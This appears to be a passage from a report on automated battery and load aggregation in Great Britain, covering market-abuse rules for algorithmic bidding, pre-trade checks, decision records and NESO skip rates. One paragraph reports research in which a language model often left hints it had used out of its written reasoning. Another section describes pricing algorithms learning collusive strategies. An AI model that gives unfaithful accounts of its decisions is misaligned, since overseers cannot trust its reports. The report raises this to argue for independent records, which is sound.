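After many devices have acted at once, Ofgem is better placed than a single aggregator to find a shared cause. It can ask every licensed controller for its instructions, software version and forecast supplier for the same half-hour, provided the companies kept the records. An aggregator has no right to demand this information from its rivals.

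The government has not set a national ramp limit for load controllers. It will require them to join the industry's technical codes, a requirement that 17 of 23 respondents supported, but the bodies that run those codes will decide which rules apply. Until they do, the main standard is the load control licence's planned duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks.

Herding is clearly foreseeable, since Britain's 2021 regulations already require random delays in chargers. An aggregator with no ramp limit would therefore struggle to defend itself by saying it could not see other fleets. One that limited its ramps, staggered its updates and gave NESO accurate plans would have a good defence. Responsibility for the remaining risk should then lie with the organisations that can limit the total across fleets: the network operator for a street, and NESO and the code bodies for the national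 grid.

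## Keeping automated bids within market rules

The example aggregator can disturb the market before any battery charges or discharges, because other companies respond to the prices and volumes it offers. Its head of trading is accountable for those offers, although the optimiser calculates nearly all of them.

### How a plan becomes a bid

A plan states how much each battery will charge or discharge. A bid also needs a price, which the optimiser derives from the value of stored energy, *v*. This is the extra profit that the plan would earn from one more kWh in the battery. Once the optimiser allows for the share of energy kept in each direction, η, and the cost of wear, w, discharging pays only when the market price is above

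v/η + w

Charging pays only when the price is below ηv.

Suppose v is 20p, η is 0.95 and w is 10p. The battery should sell above 31.1p per kWh, or £311 per MWh, buy below £190 per MWh, and do nothing between those prices. The aggregator sorts its batteries by these thresholds and adds up their output to form an offer, such as 20 MW at £290, another 25 MW at £311 and another 15 MW at £340.

A colder forecast for the evening might raise v to 25p at the next run, which would raise the battery's selling price to £363 and its buying price to £238. In a continuous market, where companies trade at any time until shortly before delivery, the software would cancel its old orders and send new ones. With orders open for eight half-hours and 288 runs a day, it could replace 2,304 orders daily to make a few dozen trades. The head of trading can reduce these replacements by having the software replace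 an order only when its price has moved by more than £5 per MWh or its volume by more than 1 MW.

Frequent changes to bids are legitimate when they follow new information, but they make problems harder to spot. An erroneous bid differs from what the company meant to offer, for example because it uses the wrong unit. A manipulative bid misleads other traders about supply, demand or price, for example by offering 60 MW that the company intends to withdraw. Pricing algorithms may also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, and they can do so with bids that are all accurate and deliverable.

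### EU rules on algorithmic trading

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011*, known as REMIT, bans insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy markets. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* amended it, adding Article 5a on algorithmic trading. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, traces the article's wording to the EU's rules for financial markets.

The EU's energy regulators work together through an agency called ACER. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which software automatically sets an order's timing, price or quantity, or manages the order afterwards, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes orders to an exchange or confirms trades does not count. The example aggregator's optimiser would count if the fleet were in the EU, even if the aggregator rented the software, because ACER's guidance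 also covers algorithms from outside vendors.

Article 5a requires a company that trades by algorithm to have effective controls and trading limits that stop erroneous orders and prevent its systems from contributing to a disorderly market. The company must fully test and monitor its systems and plan for their failure. It must also notify its national regulator and ACER of its algorithmic trading. The regulator can ask for the trading strategy, the parameters and the risk controls, and the company must keep these records for five years. From 29 October 2027, reports of standard electricity trades will include a code identifying the algorithm that placed the order.

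Small aggregators often reach an exchange through a larger trading company. If the aggregator's software sends orders straight to the exchange through the larger company's account, the arrangement is direct electronic access. The account holder must notify the regulators that it provides this access and oversee how the aggregator uses it. The aggregator must still register as a market participant and declare its own algorithm. The arrangement is not direct electronic access if the aggregator hands its trading to the larger company, which then chooses the orders. ACER reports that companies often record this distinction wrongly in the register, which matters because a company may run its strategy through another company's account.

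Compliance with the notification duty looks poor. Only 671 of the 21,169 registered companies (3%) have declared algorithmic trading, yet automated systems executed 70% of the volume on EPEX, a large European power exchange, in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. The 3% overstates the gap because only 2,812 companies traded on organised markets in the first quarter of 2026, but even if all 671 were among them, three-quarters of these active traders would not have declared any algorithmic trading.

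In August, ACER (2026) announced that the second article in its planned series on the subject explains how it is adapting its surveillance. ACER said it aims to detect abuse in both manual and automated trading. At a workshop that ACER and the European Commission held in June, 73% of 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading calls for more automated surveillance, including the use of AI (ACER, 2026).

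The most detailed practical advice is in Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), which the Nordic power exchange wrote with 20 trading companies and associations. It covers the design, testing, approval and monitoring of algorithms, and its April edition added a section on erroneous orders. It also warns that bonuses tied to trading profit can tempt traders to manipulate the market, and suggests cutting bonuses after a breach. A company whose software chooses the bids should apply the same reasoning to whoever sets the software's objective.

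In 2024 Spain's regulator, the CNMC, sanctioned Neuro Energia, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia for manipulating the Spanish intraday market with bots that sent large numbers of orders. The decisions were open to appeal. According to the CNMC, most of these orders were not genuine and did not meet the exchange's minimum requirements. They were meant to slow down the exchange's computer so that the companies' real offers would be first in the queue when new capacity to trade with France became available. The exchange ranked orders by arrival time until March 2023, when it began ranking them by price, which removed the reward for being first.

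### Australia's rules on changing a bid

Australia's National Electricity Market sets a price every five minutes. The day before dispatch, a battery operator submits up to ten prices for discharging and ten for charging. Those prices then stay fixed, but the operator can move capacity between them, which is called rebidding, until just before dispatch.

The market rules forbid bids and rebids that are false, misleading or likely to mislead. When a company makes an offer, it represents that it will not change the offer unless material conditions change. The offer is misleading if the company does not genuinely intend to honour it or has no reasonable basis for making it. Each rebid must include a brief, specific and verifiable reason and the time of the event that prompted it. If a company makes a rebid less than 15 minutes before the interval it affects, the company must also keep a record,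 made at the time, of the circumstances, its reasons and when it learned of the event.

These rules let software rebid any number of times, provided each change has a cause outside the software. Automated bidders generally meet this requirement by filling in a template with the data behind the new plan, for example "16:42, forecast price for 18:00 rose from $180 to $420". A reason such as "optimiser re-run" would not be enough, because it gives the Australian Energy Regulator no event to check. A battery that re-optimises every five minutes makes many of its changes within the last 15 minutes, so the software has to keep the fuller record almost continuously.

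An offer can be misleading even when the templated reason for changing it is true. For example, an optimiser might offer 40 MW at $100 for 18:00 when its plan already includes raising the price to $5,000 at 17:55. The rebid may cite a real change in the forecast, but the company never intended to keep the first offer. An aggregator can check for this by comparing each offer with the optimiser's plan at the time the offer was sent. It also needs to check that the equipment can deliver, since an Australian court penalised the owner of the Hornsdale battery for offering grid services that the battery could not provide.

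The rule against misleading offers replaced an older duty to bid in good faith. In 2011 the regulator lost a case under that duty against Stanwell, a Queensland generating company, over the company's rebids in 2008. Under the present rules, a court can infer a company's intention from its conduct, including a pattern of rebids. This is useful when bidding is automated, because there is often no conversation between traders to use as evidence, but there is a long and consistent pattern of bids.

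### The position in Great Britain

Great Britain kept REMIT in domestic law when it left the EU, and Ofgem enforces it. The British version still bans market manipulation, but it does not include Article 5a, which the EU added in 2024. The example aggregator therefore has no duty under Article 5a to notify regulators or control its algorithms when it trades in Britain, though it does when it trades on an EU exchange. Ofgem's guidance on AI does not create equivalent legal duties.

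British market rules don't require a company to publish a reason for each change of bid either. The main protection is that its notifications to NESO must honestly reflect what it expects to produce or consume. In 2020 the generating company InterGen agreed to pay £37 million after Ofgem found that it had sent misleading signals about whether its power stations would run over the evening peak, which led the system operator to pay it high prices to run them. A battery fleet could mislead NESO in the same way by notifying it of charging at 17:30 that the fleet's optimiser has not scheduled, and then selling a reduction in that charging. The example aggregator would therefore do well to voluntarily adopt the Australian practice of saving a reason with every change.

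### Checks before a bid leaves the company

Pre-trade checks screen the optimiser's bids before they reach the market. Those that are quickest to run and least open to dispute should come first. The table lists the checks in order for battery exports from the example fleet.

| Check | Limit | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered capacity | 100 MW | Output entered in the wrong unit | One battery's 5 kW entered as 5 MW |
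| Energy available | Stored energy above customers' reserves, counting all open sales | The same energy sold twice | A battery reading that is out of date |
| Price band | £50 to £1,000 per MWh | An export offered at −£500 | A wrong price inside the band |
| Change from the last bid | 15 MW for the same half-hour | A jump caused by a bad forecast | Slow drift over many bids |
| Cumulative loss | £25,000 a day | A run of bad trades that each look normal | A single large loss already made |

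Suppose the optimiser calculates its batteries' total output as 60,000 kilowatts. The market's form takes megawatts, but the software fails to divide by 1,000. The company would then offer 60,000 MW, more than the whole of Great Britain uses on a winter evening. The capacity check blocks the offer because it is 600 times the fleet's registered maximum, a comparison that needs no forecast or judgement. If the software divides by 1,000 twice instead, it offers 0.06 MW. That offer passes the checks on capacity, energy and price, and only the comparison with the previous bid of 60 MW reveals the error.

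The energy check must cover all the company's sales together. Exporting 60 MW for half an hour delivers 30 MWh and takes 31.6 MWh out of the batteries. With 2 kWh set aside in each of 20,000 batteries, a full fleet has 160 MWh available, enough for five such half-hours. A sixth sale would look reasonable on its own, but delivering it would use energy from customers' reserves.

The loss check must include estimated losses on trades that have not yet settled. If the software has sold 30 MWh at £100 per MWh and buying it back would now cost £900 per MWh, the potential loss is already £24,000, close to the daily limit. A limit that counted only settled trades would not trigger for days.

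The checks should take their limits from a source that the optimiser does not use. Otherwise one wrong figure for the fleet's capacity could both cause a bad bid and let it pass the check. The company must decide in advance what happens when a bid is blocked. Leaving the previous bid in the market is risky if 3,000 batteries have since lost their connection, so the software might withdraw the unsold part of that bid and alert the duty manager. The head of trading can approve an exception to the price band during a genuine shortage, but should not be able to waive the capacity check.

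### The Finnish bid error of November 2023

Kinect Energy, a trading company, made this mistake with units, or one very like it, in Finland. On 23 November 2023 it offered 5,787 MW for every hour of the following day at −€500 per MWh, the lowest price the auction allowed. This was around half the generation expected in the country and about 100 times a normal offer, according to the Finnish government's account in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). The price stayed at −€500 for ten hours in freezing weather. It averaged −€203.40 over the whole day, according to Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023).

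Kinect had meant to buy electricity that day. Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?*, a Finnish newspaper report, cites the company's explanation to the energy regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's forecast by 1,000 and that a stand-in trader, unaware of the error, submitted the final order. Pekka Salomaa, a director at the Finnish energy industry's association, wondered whether somebody had confused kilowatts with megawatts. That would fit the factor of 1,000, but the published version of Kinect's explanation leaves out how the error arose.

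None of these accounts describes an algorithm choosing or sending the order. Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* reported that Kinect at first blamed an "internal system error", but the company later attributed the mistake to human error. The case is therefore evidence about missing checks rather than automated trading. An automated bidder given the same forecast would have made the same offer, and no experienced trader would have had a chance to notice it.

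In June 2023 Nord Pool told regulators that it ran its own check, comparing incoming orders with those of previous trading days. The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Request for information* (2023), sent on behalf of all the Nordic regulators, asked whether Nord Pool had spotted the order before passing it on for the price calculation. The order still went through, and the exchanges refused to correct the result afterwards.

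Kinect lost about €50 million. Selling 5,787 MW for 24 hours at an average of −€203.40 per MWh would have cost it €28 million. It then had to buy the same energy back on the intraday market at €70 to €80 per MWh, which adds about €10 million. More expensive purchases or other charges presumably account for the rest. Other companies also lost money, while customers on hourly tariffs got very cheap power for a day and pushed Finnish consumption to its highest level of the year.

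Power stations faced paying to generate, and if they had shut down, Finland would have been far short of electricity for half the day. Fingrid, the system operator, urged companies to trade actively, generators stayed ready, and Kinect bought back nearly everything it had oversold. Finland's government feared that such a small company might abandon its commitments.

The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found no breach of obligations by the exchange, Nord Pool. In December 2025, however, the Finnish regulator asked the country's Market Court to fine the trader, Kinect's Swedish company, for market manipulation under REMIT. Finland also asked the European Commission to oblige exchanges to correct obvious mistakes. Until exchanges have to do so, a company should assume that no one will catch the errors its own checks miss.

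### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pre-trade checks cannot detect high prices that result from several companies' algorithms adapting to one another. Most of the research on this uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a score Q for each action *a* it could take in each situation *s*, and updates that score after every round:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

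Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns, δ is the weight it gives to future profit, and the last term is the best score available in the next situation, s′. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest score and sometimes tries a random one.

The best-known experiment, by Emilio Calvano and three other economists in 2020, did not model electricity. Algorithms repeatedly set prices for two simulated companies, knowing only their own company's profits and both companies' prices in the previous round. The companies gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit they would have made as a single monopoly. In the study's basic market, that meant prices roughly 15% to 22% above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. This looks like the punishment that holds a human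 cartel together, although nobody had programmed the algorithms to do it.

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied algorithms that trade energy stored in batteries. The algorithms were given only past prices and their own profits, and they quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Batteries can produce such outcomes by trading less, because each MWh they move from night to evening raises the night price and lowers the evening price, narrowing the difference their operators profit from.

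Suppose the price is £50 at night and £200 in the evening, and each MWh that batteries shift raises the night price by £1 and lowers the evening price by £1. The table shows the size of the effect in this small invented market, ignoring losses and wear.

| Who owns the batteries | Energy shifted | Evening price |
|---|---|---|
| Many small companies | 75 MWh | £125 |
| Two companies, each maximising its own profit | 50 MWh | £150 |
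| Two companies acting as one | 37.5 MWh | £162.50 |

Two independent owners keep the price £25 above the competitive level without colluding. Learned collusion would add another £12.50. An investigator who found an evening price of £155 would have trouble telling which of the two had caused it, particularly in a real market, where demand and costs change constantly.

Studies of power stations differ on whether automated bidding leads to collusion. Danial Esmaeili Aliabadi and Katrina Chan (2022) found that simulated generators using neural networks to choose their bids could collude unintentionally, and warned that publishing more market information could make this easier. But when Christoph Graf and colleagues tested another learning method in a simulated electricity auction, it reached the ordinary competitive equilibrium in up to 99% of runs with well-chosen settings.

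In Calvano's experiment, the effect was smaller when there were more companies or when the algorithms gave little weight to future profits. Abada and Lambin traced much of it to algorithms that stopped exploring too soon and never learned that undercutting a rival would be profitable. If they are right, better algorithms might compete harder. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders colluded when winners paid their own bid, but not when they paid the second-highest bid.

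The time algorithms need to learn to cooperate is another obstacle. Calvano's algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take about eight years in a market that clears every five minutes. A company could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulator, but the algorithm would then learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real ones may behave differently.

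No regulator or court is known to have found algorithms learning to collude in a real electricity market. One possible reason, judging by operators' descriptions of their software, is that most batteries run on optimisation with forecast prices rather than on algorithms that learn pricing by trial and error. An optimiser that treats the forecast price as fixed won't withhold energy to raise it, but one that models its own effect on the price might, so the head of trading should know which kind the company has bought. The closest real evidence comes from German petrol stations. Economists had to infer which stations used pricing software, but found that margins rose in local markets once all the competing stations appeared to have adopted it.

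A Danish trading company, Effekthandel, set the prices at which 49 power plants offered reserve capacity to the system operator, Energinet. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Maritime and Commercial High Court* (2025) reports that the court found illegal coordination by Effekthandel and five of the plants in six test cases. Energinet is now claiming about 150 million kroner in compensation, according to B.T.'s *Energinet kræver erstatning efter kraftvarmeværkers priskoordinering* (2026). That case involved people, but a software supplier that sets bids for several competing battery fleets would be in much the same position as Effekthandel. Its customers should insist that it does not use one fleet's confidential data to price another's bids or set bids to maximise the fleets' combined profit.

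### Judging intent when no person chose the bid

Under REMIT, a regulator does not always have to prove intent to establish market manipulation, as it can be enough that an order was likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. *REMIT fine in Lithuania* (Aviv, 2026) describes how the country's regulator applied this to a mistake, fining the grid operator Litgrid €21,500 over an erroneous sell order from 2022. An aggregator therefore gains little by arguing that nobody chose its software's bid. Intent can still affect the size of a penalty, and it matters more under Australia's rule on genuine intention.

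Where intent does matter, investigators can look at what people decided before and after the bid. An algorithm might learn that offering 20 MW and withdrawing it just before trading closes pushes the price in the company's favour. Nobody wrote that strategy, and on the first night the company may have been only careless in testing. But the company has chosen the strategy if its surveillance system then flags 40 similar withdrawals and the head of trading leaves the algorithm running because it is profitable.

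Competition law is much harder to apply to collusion that algorithms learn on their own. EU and British law prohibits agreements and other coordination between companies, but lets each company adapt independently to what its rivals do. Two aggregators whose algorithms each learned to hold back energy, with no contact and no shared supplier, may have broken no rule even if consumers paid more. Regulators could change how the market works instead of trying to find a company at fault. Alberta did something similar in 2017, when its utilities commission ended the near-real-time publication of companies' offers because of concerns that rivals were using them to coordinate.

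## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

A company can explain a bid or a setpoint only if it saved enough information when the software acted. A good test is whether an outsider could repeat the calculation behind one decision and find out what caused the outcome, without help from the company's staff. The table lists the possible causes and how the outsider would check each one.

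| Possible cause | What the outsider compares |
|---|---|
| Data | The readings the optimiser used, with later meter readings |
| Forecast | The predicted price, weather and demand, with the actual ones |
| Limits | The limits in force, with the versions their owners approved |
| Optimiser | The recorded plan, with a fresh run on the same inputs |
| Guardrail | The proposed setpoint, with the one sent |
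| Device | The setpoint the device acknowledged, with its metered power |
| Person | The plan, with any override or manual command |

### The full record for one battery

Suppose a household in the example fleet asks why its battery slowed down at 17:40 on 12 January, when prices were high. The aggregator's record of that decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Source or authority |
|---|---|---|
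| Decision | Battery 07412, run 213 of 288, started 17:40:00 | Aggregator's schedule |
| Input snapshot | 6.1 kWh stored, discharging at 5 kW, read at 17:38:52 | Device maker's cloud service |
| Forecast | Imbalance price of 40p per kWh, from forecasting model 31 | Head of engineering approved the model |
| Software versions | Optimiser 8.4, guardrail 3.2 | Head of engineering |
| Objective | Lowest cost, with wear at 10p per kWh | Commercial director |
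| Limits, version 88 | Reserve 2 kWh; discharge up to 5 kW; street export cap 15 kW | Customer; device maker; network operator |
| Solver status | Best plan found, after 31 seconds | Optimiser |
| Value of stored energy | 20p per kWh | Optimiser |
| Binding limit | Discharge up to 5 kW, shadow price 8.95p per kWh | Optimiser |
| Proposed setpoint | Discharge at 5 kW | Optimiser |
| Guardrail change | Cut to 4 kW, because a new export cap of 9 kW arrived at 17:40:20 | Network operator's control manager |
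| Sent setpoint | Discharge at 4 kW, sent 17:40:40, expires 17:50:40 | Aggregator |
| Acknowledgement | Accepted at 17:40:42 | Battery |
| Meter reading | 0.345 kWh discharged from 17:40 to 17:45 | Household's battery meter |
| Overrides | None | Customer and duty manager |

The optimiser proposed full power, and the guardrail reduced it because the network operator had lowered the street's export cap 20 seconds after the optimiser read its inputs. The aggregator can tell the household this, and the network operator can explain why it lowered the cap.

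The battery also carried out the command. Five minutes at 4 kW would deliver 0.333 kWh, and the extra 0.012 kWh comes from the first 42 seconds, when the battery was still following its previous setpoint of 5 kW.

This record alone does not show why the cut was 1 kW. The guardrail had to remove 3 kW in total to meet the new cap, and it took 1 kW from each of three batteries on the street, so the record needs a link to the other two batteries' records. When devices share a limit, an outsider needs the records for all of them to judge how the software treated any one.

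### Storage and review

At 200 bytes for each of the 17.28 million setpoints, the example fleet produces about 3.5 GB of records a day, or 1.3 TB a year. The table above would take more than 200 bytes as text, but most of its entries are the same for thousands of devices, so the aggregator can save the forecast, objective and software versions once per run and put a short code for them in each device's record. If storage costs 2p per GB a month, storing a year of these records costs about £25 a month.

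The aggregator should design these records to be searchable, because people cannot read them all, just as they cannot approve every setpoint in advance. Staff need to be able to list every case in which the guardrail changed a setpoint, the metered power differed from the instruction by more than 10%, or a reading was more than ten minutes old. They also need to be able to find every decision that used a particular limit or software version, because one wrong value can affect the whole fleet.

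### Clocks, alterations and privacy

The order of events in the battery's record depends on clocks in several companies. If the clock on the server that received the new export cap were 30 seconds slow, the server would record the cap's arrival as 17:39:50. It would then look as if the optimiser had already received the cap and failed to apply it. Companies can reduce these errors by synchronising their clocks to a common time source and recording when each message was sent and received. Numbering the messages preserves their order even if a clock is wrong. Times should be recorded in UTC because the local time 01:30 occurs twice on the night the clocks go back.

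The company also has to show that nobody has changed the records since. One common method links them in a chain:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each record gets a short code computed from its contents and the code of the record before it. Changing a single digit in an old record changes its code and every later one. A company could still rewrite all the records and recompute their codes, so it should give each day's final code to an outside body, such as its auditor. Staff who find a mistake add a correction and leave the original in place.

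The chain proves only that a record has not changed since the company wrote it. It does not reveal false entries or telephone calls that nobody logged. When a person overrides the software, the system should therefore prompt them for a reason at that moment and save what was on the screen.

How long to keep the records depends on who may need them. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum would expire before British settlement ends, so the example aggregator could keep complete dispatch records for 18 months, any EU trading records for the required five years, and records involved in a dispute until it ends. It must keep the old software and forecasting models for just as long, because rerunning the decisions requires them.

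Detailed records are also a risk to the household. A year of plug-in times shows when a driver usually leaves for work, and a battery's output can reveal that a family is on holiday. The aggregator can store names and addresses separately from the dispatch records, restrict who may connect the two, and log each time somebody does. These steps do not make the data anonymous, because a distinctive routine can identify a household without its name.

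Deleting personal data would normally break the chain of codes. The aggregator can avoid this by encrypting each household's records with a separate key and building the chain from the encrypted versions. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key. The records become unreadable, but an auditor can still verify the chain.

### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, an investigator loads the saved inputs, limits and software versions, runs the optimiser again and compares the new plan with the recorded one. If they match, the investigator can change one item at a time to see its effect. For example, if replaying the battery's decision with the previous export cap of 15 kW produced a setpoint of 5 kW, that would show that the new cap caused the slowdown.

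Longer events take more work to reconstruct. Suppose a battery holds 2 kWh when the power fails at 19:00, and the aggregator had lowered the battery's reserve from 4 kWh to 2 kWh the day before. An investigator wants to know whether the software would have drained the battery that far under the earlier limit. Because each run moves only about 0.4 kWh, the investigator has to replay the whole evening, starting each run from the energy level the previous simulated run left.

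With the old reserve, the battery would have stopped discharging at 4 kWh. Suppose also that the forecast price was 60p but the actual price was only 25p, too low to justify discharging at all. Replaying the evening with an accurate forecast would then also leave the battery with at least 4 kWh. Correcting either the limit or the forecast would have prevented the problem, so both the customer director and the head of engineering need to explain their part in it.

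#### Explanations from an optimiser and from a language model

An optimiser's binding limits are a result of the same calculation that chose the setpoint, and an outsider can check them with a calculator. For the battery at 17:40, the price has to equal the value of the stored energy after losses, plus wear, plus the shadow price of the discharge limit:

40 = 20/0.95 + 10 + 8.95

The sum is correct, so the record shows why the optimiser chose full power. Discharging was worth 8.95p per kWh more than it cost, and the battery's maximum power was the only limit on how fast the optimiser discharged it.

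An agent built on a language model can also explain its choice, perhaps by writing that prices were high and the household's reserve was safe. That explanation is also generated text, and it may leave out what determined the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may be more reliable, but an aggregator would still need independent evidence. If an agent writes the optimisation problem, the aggregator should save the problem, the data the agent retrieved and the solver's output alongside the agent's explanation.

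Binding limits can explain a plan for a given forecast, but not why a deep-learning model predicted a price of 40p. Ofgem states in its AI guidance that AI systems cannot be fully tested or completely explained, and gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. An investigator can measure how wrong the forecast was and test how it changes with different inputs, but may never find a simple reason for the error.

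#### Where replay fails

Replay can produce a different plan even when the records are complete. A solver limited to 60 seconds may find a better plan on a faster computer. Two plans may also cost the same, so one run might discharge one household's battery and the next its neighbour's. The aggregator can save the time limit, the type of computer and any random starting values. If the plans still differ, the investigator should compare their costs before concluding that something went wrong.

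Decisions made by software that learns continuously are harder to replay. The hotel cooling system tested by Ali and colleagues updates its forecasting model every five minutes, so its operator would have to save the model at every update. A supplier may also withdraw old versions of software it hosts, so the aggregator's contract should require the supplier to keep them available or rerun decisions on request.

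Replay also cannot show whether the original data were right. If a battery reported 6 kWh when it held 2 kWh, the optimiser will make the same bad decision again and the plans will match. And a replay cannot show how customers, competitors or the market would have responded to a different decision.

### NESO's skip rates

Britain's system operator, NESO, publishes an unusual amount of data about its dispatch decisions, and outsiders have argued for years about what the data mean. Much of the argument concerns skips, which occur when NESO's control room accepts a bid or offer in the Balancing Mechanism although a cheaper one was available.

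Battery owners were the first to complain. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reported that their trade body, the Electricity Storage Network, wrote an open letter in August 2023 about an average skip rate of 80% for large batteries. The system operator hired the consultancy LCP Delta the following month to investigate. Until NESO adopted an official method for calculating skip rates in December 2024, outside analysts used their own. *Skip rates* (2024), by the research company Modo Energy, put the rate for batteries at 90% in December 2023 and 76% in August 2024.

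#### How NESO calculates the rate

NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) describes the official calculation. For each five-minute period, NESO adds up the energy it accepted and works out the cheapest way it could have obtained the same amount. Any energy in that cheapest set that it did not accept counts as skipped. The skip rate is the skipped energy divided by the accepted energy.

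Suppose the control room accepts 10 MWh from each of three units, at £60, £80 and £110 per MWh, and skips a battery that offered 10 MWh at £70 per MWh. The cheapest 30 MWh would have included the battery instead of the £110 unit. The skip rate is 10/30, or 33%, and the skip costs £400.

NESO first removes, in five stages, the options that its engineers could not have used: extra output from wind farms, units that need too much notice, units that would worsen a bottleneck in the network, and changes that would reverse an earlier instruction. It also separates actions taken to keep the network secure from those that only balance supply and demand. If the control room in the example had accepted another 20 MWh for network reasons, the official rate that counts only energy balancing would still be 33%, but the one that counts both kinds of action would be 10/50, or 20%. NESO uses the first, higher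 rate as its headline figure.

An outsider can repeat much of this calculation, because most of the data come from Elexon's public service. The main obstacle is the lack of public network data. NESO treats a bottleneck as active when the flow is within 5% of its limit, but does not publish the flows, the limits or the list of units behind each bottleneck. NESO's *Skip rates* explains that the data are sensitive and that NESO must also comply with REMIT. A battery owner can therefore see that NESO excluded a battery from the calculation because of a bottleneck, but cannot check whether the bottleneck was real.

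NESO also cannot apply the method to earlier years, because it did not keep some of the data long enough. Nobody can now tell how much of the fall from the 80% and 90% estimates is real improvement and how much comes from the change of definition.

LCP Delta later checked the arithmetic in NESO's estimate of what skips cost between January and September 2025, but not the underlying records. According to the consultancy's statement, which NESO published, it assumed that the prices, volumes and classifications NESO supplied were correct.

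#### The latest figures

| Period | Skip rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% | All technologies |
| December 2025 | 32% | All technologies |
| January to June 2025 | 49% | Batteries |
| January to June 2026 | 38% | Batteries |
| January to June 2026 | 31% | All technologies |
| June 2026 | 35% | All technologies |
| July 2026 | 39% | All technologies |

The battery figures come from ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). In *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, announced a target skip rate of 30% for the first half of 2026, which NESO narrowly missed. He declined to set separate targets for each technology, although many companies wanted batteries to have the same rate as fossil-fuel plants.

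NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) states that July's 39% skip rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than a year earlier. Skipped energy rose from 205 GWh to 241 GWh, but the rate fell because the energy in the cheapest set grew faster, from 493 GWh to 615 GWh.

Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. Batteries offered more than twice as much energy between June and August as in the previous summer, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount as before. Both accounts can be correct, because NESO's July figure covers bids and offers from every technology, while Modo Energy compares what batteries offered with what NESO accepted. Some of those offers may have been too expensive to be in the cheapest set.

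A skip can also be sensible, because NESO assesses each five-minute period separately and a choice that lowers the cost of the whole day may still count as a skip. This happens when a battery behind a bottleneck repeatedly sells power that the network cannot carry, and NESO has to pay it to stop each time. An engineer may skip the battery to break the cycle. NESO consulted in October and November 2026 on how to treat such batteries.

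The published data show what NESO skipped much more clearly than why. NESO has hired another consultancy, Baringa Partners, to look for causes with machine learning. Analysts would have to infer less if the control room recorded a reason with each instruction. More complete data from batteries will also help. A rule change with a deadline of 5 November 2026 requires battery operators to tell NESO how much energy their batteries can deliver or absorb. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether an engineer reasonably doubted that a battery could deliver or overlooked it.

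### The inquiries into NESO's records

In the summer of 2026, a dispute about NESO's internal records became a political issue. During extreme heat on 23 June, the grid's frequency stayed below 49.8 hertz, the lower end of NESO's normal range, for extended periods in the evening. Dyke reports in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* that the lowest value that week was 49.66 hertz. He described the normal range as an internal guideline and stressed that the frequency had stayed above the statutory limit of 49.5 hertz, that no line or cable had been overloaded and that no customer had lost supply.

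Claire Coutinho, then the opposition's energy spokesperson, said whistleblowers at NESO had contacted her. NESO's *Investigation following alleged whistleblowing* (2026) sets out the allegations she passed to the Information Commissioner in July. Senior managers allegedly told control-room staff to keep "live documents" with no version history, so that there would be no audit trail to release under freedom of information law. Corporate affairs staff allegedly urged the control room not to take certain stabilising actions, to protect NESO's reputation. In Parliament, Coutinho also reported an allegation that the grid had failed to meet its security standards on 23 June. In a letter that month, NESO (2026) replied that it had policies and procedures to prevent such conduct, but took the allegations seriously and was setting up an independent investigation.

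*Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits* (Jones, 2026) reported in August that leaked NESO papers recorded five breaches of network constraints on 23 June. This does not necessarily contradict Dyke's statement about overloads, because NESO sets these limits so that the network can survive a fault. If no fault occurs, a flow can exceed its limit without overloading anything.

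#### The investigation by Eversheds Sutherland

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland investigated the allegations about records and interference. It reported to a panel made up of a NESO non-executive director, an Ofgem director and a representative of the government as shareholder. The firm interviewed 36 witnesses and published its report on 19 October.

According to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026), the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records, or that corporate affairs staff had directly interfered in the control room's decisions. It had no remit to decide whether the grid had met its security standards.

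The report also criticised NESO for "cultural, governance and control issues" and a "significant disconnect" between control-room staff and the leadership (quoted in Young, 2026, *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership*). NESO accepted all the recommendations.

#### Ofgem's review

Ofgem separately ordered a technical review of the whole week, using its powers under NESO's licence. The terms of reference, in Ofgem's *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026), cover whether the control room's records are sufficient to show what staff decided and why, and whether remedies that NESO identified afterwards would have been achievable at the time, given the pressure on staff and the information they had. The second question matters for any replay, because an analyst with days to study an event can find a solution that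 control room staff could not have found in ten minutes.

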